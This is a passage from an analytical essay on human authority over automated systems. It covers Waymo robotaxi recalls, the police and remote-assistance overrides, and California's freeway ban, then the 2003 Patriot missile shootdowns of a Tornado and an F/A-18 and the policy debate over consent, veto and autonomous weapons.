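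Waymo says it added the manual takeover at the request of emergency services and wants to use it as little as possible. It has also trained 1,000 first responders in San Francisco. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that this still left police and firefighters to provide roadside assistance for a private company. The objection is reasonable, because Waymo saves money when a public employee does its recovery work. Removing the takeover for that reason would be a mistake, but the city could charge Waymo for each use and limit how long it can take to answer an emergency call.

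### Hand signals and closed lanes

Police also override robotaxis without getting in. An officer directing traffic can require a car to wait at a green light or go through a red one. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, then lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's recall filing, says the junction then appeared clear and the car moved forward, hitting a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

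The officer's order should have lasted until the officer withdrew it, but the car obeyed it only while the officer was in view. Naval crews have the opposite problem with battleshort, which can stay on long after the reason for it has gone. Similarly, a car that obeyed every stop order indefinitely would block the junction if the officer finished work and left. When the car loses sight of the officer, it could instead stay stopped and ask an agent to look for a signal to proceed.

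Waymo's cars have also driven into areas closed to traffic. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise a zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car endangered road workers while avoiding another hazard.

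The problem returned that autumn, when three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a traffic break as police weaving slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

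On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other market the same day. The company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

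Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over hand-directed junctions (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Both covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had finished installing the update for hand-directed junctions on 6 November. It was still working on a permanent remedy for closed freeway lanes and would keep its cars off freeways in the meantime. AutoSpies reports 11 incidents behind the freeway recall between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision.

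Remote assistance is a poor defence against this kind of error because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone will not request help with it. Waymo could have its agents monitor freeway trips continuously, but an agent would need to notice the mistake and stop the car within seconds, over a link designed for giving advice. Keeping the cars off freeways is slower to reverse but does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts.

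### How much authority people should have

The companies argue that the car should be able to refuse a remote worker's instruction because its sensors show the road as it is now, while the worker sees a delayed picture and may lose the connection. Aurora also argues that because nobody can steer its trucks remotely, an intruder can't either. Waymo also cites its overall record. It reported in February 2026 that, over 127 million miles, its cars had been in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That is the company's own comparison, but even a much smaller improvement would save many lives if it held up at scale.

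Critics reply that a good average does not excuse repeated failures of the same kind. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Axios that a system that cannot handle sirens in a crisis should be out of service until the company proves it can. Markey's office wants federal standards for remote staff and says these workers should generally hold a US driving licence. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences and receive training in US road rules.

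A driving licence would show that an agent had learned some traffic law, but would only weakly test the kind of judgement that went wrong in Austin. Regulators could instead test agents on difficult recorded scenes involving school buses, road closures and hand signals, and publish their error rates. Waymo already certifies its agents for each type of request, retrains them every six months and had an outside firm audit the programme in 2025. Published error rates would let others judge whether that training works.

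The Austin case also gives only partial support to those who want humans to have more authority. The car stopped correctly, and a human sent it past the bus. The result would have been the same if the agent had been able to force the car to obey. There is a stronger case for giving people more power to hold a car back, because a mistaken order to pass a school bus could kill a child, whereas waiting unnecessarily delays the car by a minute. But at a blocked junction, where waiting is dangerous, an officer at the scene should be able to move the car at walking pace without a minute-long phone call.

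Koopman suggests that states also give the automated driver something like the penalty points on a human's licence. A human who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. But Waymo's software drives more than 4 million miles a week, as much as 16,000 people who each drive 250 miles, so a points limit meant for one person would ban almost any large fleet, however careful. Since the cars all run much the same software, a violation that recurs after the company claims to have fixed it is strong evidence against the whole fleet. A state could count those repeats and suspend driving only in the conditions where they occur. In Austin, that would have kept Waymo's cars off the roads during school bus hours, as the district had asked in November 2025.

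## Missile defence: holding fire when the system says shoot

The US Army's Patriot system launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar follows each object in the sky as a *track*, and its computer classifies the track as friendly or as some kind of threat. In one mode Patriot fires at threats by itself, so soldiers override it by holding fire, and they may die if a missile is flying at them.

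Holding fire can be more dangerous for the crew than shooting, because if the track is a missile, it may hit them or the troops they are protecting. But firing on a friendly aircraft will probably kill everyone on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### How sure a crew needs to be

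Let p be the chance that the track is a missile. Suppose that firing saves three lives on average if it is a missile and costs two if it is an aircraft. Firing then saves more lives than it costs if

3 × p > 2 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a crew that is only half sure can have good reason to fire.

The overall success rate from 2003 is weak evidence of how far a crew should have trusted the computer when it mistook the Tornado for an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's signals. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them against real missiles. That is 82 per cent, about twice the threshold, which seems to favour a crew that always fires. But all nine were tactical ballistic missiles, which climb steeply and then fall on a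 target fairly close by, and none was an anti-radiation missile.

Real missiles were also very rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. The two losses amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but 18 per cent of the 11 engagements. A system can therefore identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still fire many of its shots at friendly ones.

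### Consent and veto on a Patriot

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the Patriot missile system's two modes. It fires only after an operator authorises it in semi-automatic (consent) mode, and fires unless an operator stops it in automatic (veto) mode. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

The time available depends on the approaching object in both modes, so semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must consent to firing, gives them no extra time. If they are still undecided when time runs out, Patriot has already fired in automatic mode, while in semi-automatic mode nothing stops the object, even if it is a missile.

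Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many aircraft could be mistaken for missiles, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the system.

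### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to an airbase in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched the criteria that Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

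The battery then sent the Tornado a coded radio query. Friendly aircraft carry *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment that replies automatically, but the Tornado's did not, probably because it had lost power. The cockpit had no warning for some faults of that kind. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

Silence is stronger evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft rarely fail to answer. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of a missile at 1 to 100. If only 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, silence raises the odds to even, so p is 0.5 and the crew in the earlier example should fire. If 20 per cent fail to answer, silence raises the odds only to 5 to 100, so p is just under 0.05 and the crew should hold fire. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly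 in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Its public summary gives no failure rate, but a crew that knew about those exercises would have had reason to treat silence as weak evidence.

The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and given too little attention to the threats in Iraq and to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

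The F-16's automatic pull-up waits until the last moment it can still work, whereas these crews had learned to act early. Firing early may leave time for a second shot if the first misses, but it gives up whatever the crew could have learned by watching the track for another 20 seconds.

The battery also had little information from outside because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". This referred to the lack of a direct link with headquarters, not to automatic firing.

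### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired without a further order.

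Hawley attributes the reported missile to radar interference, which had created a false track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

While the launchers were on standby, the crew had to consent to firing rather than veto it, but the order that gave this consent sounded like an order to get ready. The remote agent in Austin made a similar mistake when answering a question about a school bus without necessarily meaning to send the car past it. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers would have separated getting ready from consenting to fire, although that mode gives crews less help against a real ballistic missile. A warning beside the launcher control, such as "Battery in automatic: it will fire when ready", might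 also have prevented the mistake without slowing anyone down.

### Where the accounts differ

The sources disagree about which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says it was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's mistake and approved the shot. Hawley treats both losses as consequences of relying on automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew launching the missile but does not name a mode. If Scharre is right, people approved one mistaken shot and failed to stop the other, so requiring operators to approve each shot, instead of only letting them veto it, would not have prevented both losses. Automation bias can affect an operator in either mode.

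The two governments also explained the Tornado's loss differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, blamed the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed the faulty IFF equipment as only one of eight contributory factors. The British list is more useful for preventing another loss because five of its factors concern how the battery classified tracks, trained, communicated and decided to fire.

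Accounts also differ on the Tornado's route. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), a Government Executive article on an Army briefing, says the aircraft reportedly missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. The Ministry of Defence says the Tornado followed the published procedures for speed and height. Both could be true if it flew at the right speed and height in the wrong place. But the British inquiry also found that a route planned around the Patriot batteries might have taken the Tornado elsewhere.

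Central Command's account of the shooting down of the F/A-18 leaves out the false track. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries that run the same software, or are close to the same source of interference, can make the same mistake.

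The Washington Post also says that the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which quotes Central Command's summary more closely, says that the centre breached procedure by ordering the battery to "launch status", and that the battery then fired two missiles. That wording fits Hawley's account, in which an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

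Accounts of the aftermath differ too. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. White's father, citing Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son reported seeing them launch. The board's criticism seems harsh, because in that time the director would have had to realise that an order to prepare had started an attack, doubt a track that several posts had confirmed, and send the abort.

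### Authority arranged before the track appears

A crew with a minute to decide can't work out how much risk to friendly pilots is acceptable, so commanders decide much of that beforehand through *rules of engagement*, orders that state when soldiers may fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 complied with rules that let it fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. As with battleshort, people far from the scene had accepted a risk that others would bear. The British inquiry concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

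Air defence commanders also commonly set a *weapon control status*, which they can tighten or relax as conditions change.

| Status | What a crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order |

The strictest status might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003 but did have a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly aircraft was therefore in more danger if the computer labelled it a missile than if it labelled it an unknown aircraft, so the safety of the self-defence exception depended on the accuracy of the label.

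Commanders can also reserve airspace for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors, which could protect an aircraft whose IFF equipment had failed without the pilot's knowledge. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew about the fault. But a damaged aircraft may stray outside a corridor, and an enemy who learns where the corridor is may fly through it.

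A higher headquarters can keep the decision for itself. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. An Air Force controller should know much better than a battery where friendly aircraft are. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

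A middle course would be to let batteries fire at ballistic missiles by themselves but require crews to call headquarters, if there is time, about a suspected anti-radiation missile. If the call took 30 seconds, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had about 30 seconds to act on the answer. However, the call would have needed a reliable link, which that battery lacked. The rule also would not have saved the F/A-18, which was mistaken for a ballistic missile.

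### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 directive. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. The definition includes systems that an operator can override, and Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit it.

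According to Scharre (2023), the directive requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand, for example because they make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A console that met those rules should have warned the tactical director in 2003 that a ready launcher would fire. But the rules do not set a minimum time for a decision, so an operator could understand the display and still not have time to decide.

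The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts from this review some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which many weapons arrive at once. The exemption covers only systems that target equipment rather than people, and these systems must still have usable controls. A Patriot battery that guards an airbase seems to fit the exemption better than one that follows an advancing division.

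The policy relaxes senior review where an operator has the least time to intervene. One practical reason is that a base under heavy missile attack may have no other defence. Officials can also waive the review for urgent military needs. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urges the Department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Without that transparency, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the Department was using its exceptions sparingly.

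In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* still listed the January 2023 edition as the latest. This is weak evidence that the policy did not change in 2025 or 2026, because a catalogue may omit an amendment or separate guidance.

### The dispute over very short vetoes

Hawley argues that a human veto often provides little real control. US air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined the term, and in his experience developers may count a "warm body" at the controls as enough. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the 2003 losses, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that training can completely solve the problem,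 because people are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then taking over immediately.

Scharre points out that people still limited the damage in 2003. Operators could halt the Patriots after a mistake, whereas a weapon with nobody to stop it might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. He thinks it entirely possible that the Tornado error would have recurred, given enough encounters with aircraft, and notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. This is a strong argument for keeping a human who can switch the weapon off. It is a weaker argument for giving a human a veto over each shot, because an operator can stop the next mistake without having recognised the first one in time.

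Scharre's best example of a person recognising a false alarm comes from the Soviet nuclear warning system. In September 1983 the system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His reason for doubt did not depend on the suspect computer, and he had minutes to act on it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less time and little independent information.

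Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that overriding individual decisions at the last minute is the wrong safeguard for fast combat. Every system has to balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people, and he thinks commanders should set that balance beforehand through doctrine and rules of engagement. A tired or frightened operator will apply it less consistently. If the cues that guide a good operator are systematic, designers can in principle build them into the system. If a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive data, he sees little reason to expect one person under pressure to do better.

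The Tornado shootdown is a difficult case for this argument because the rules set in advance were at fault. The missile criteria were too broad and the rules of engagement too weak, and the crew followed both. Santoro could fairly answer that this calls for better rules, and the British inquiry wanted criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. But someone has to notice that a rule is bad before it kills people. Crews who have learned to doubt the system are well placed to do this, because they see the rule's results.

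The Modern War Institute essay would still have operators watch the whole system during combat and step in if it showed signs of going wrong. Commanders did something close to this when they put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, but a misunderstanding of that precaution led to the loss of the F/A-18. Changes made during a campaign also need testing and practice, even if commanders have only a few days to make them.

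Santoro's objection is strongest where the operator has no more information than the system. An operator who knows that a Tornado is due back on that bearing has a good reason to hold fire. Commanders could set a rule in advance that if a suspected anti-radiation missile is on a return route, the crew should wait until the last moment at which a shot would still work. The commanders would then have decided how much danger to accept, and the crew would only have to judge whether a friendly aircraft might be there, which they could do in a minute.

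Crews would have to practise that decision with false alarms mixed in among real attacks. After 2003 the Army began teaching them to query the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that training did not become substantially longer and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. He also warns that in a saturation attack, a crew that insisted on checking every track could leave too little time to stop the missiles.
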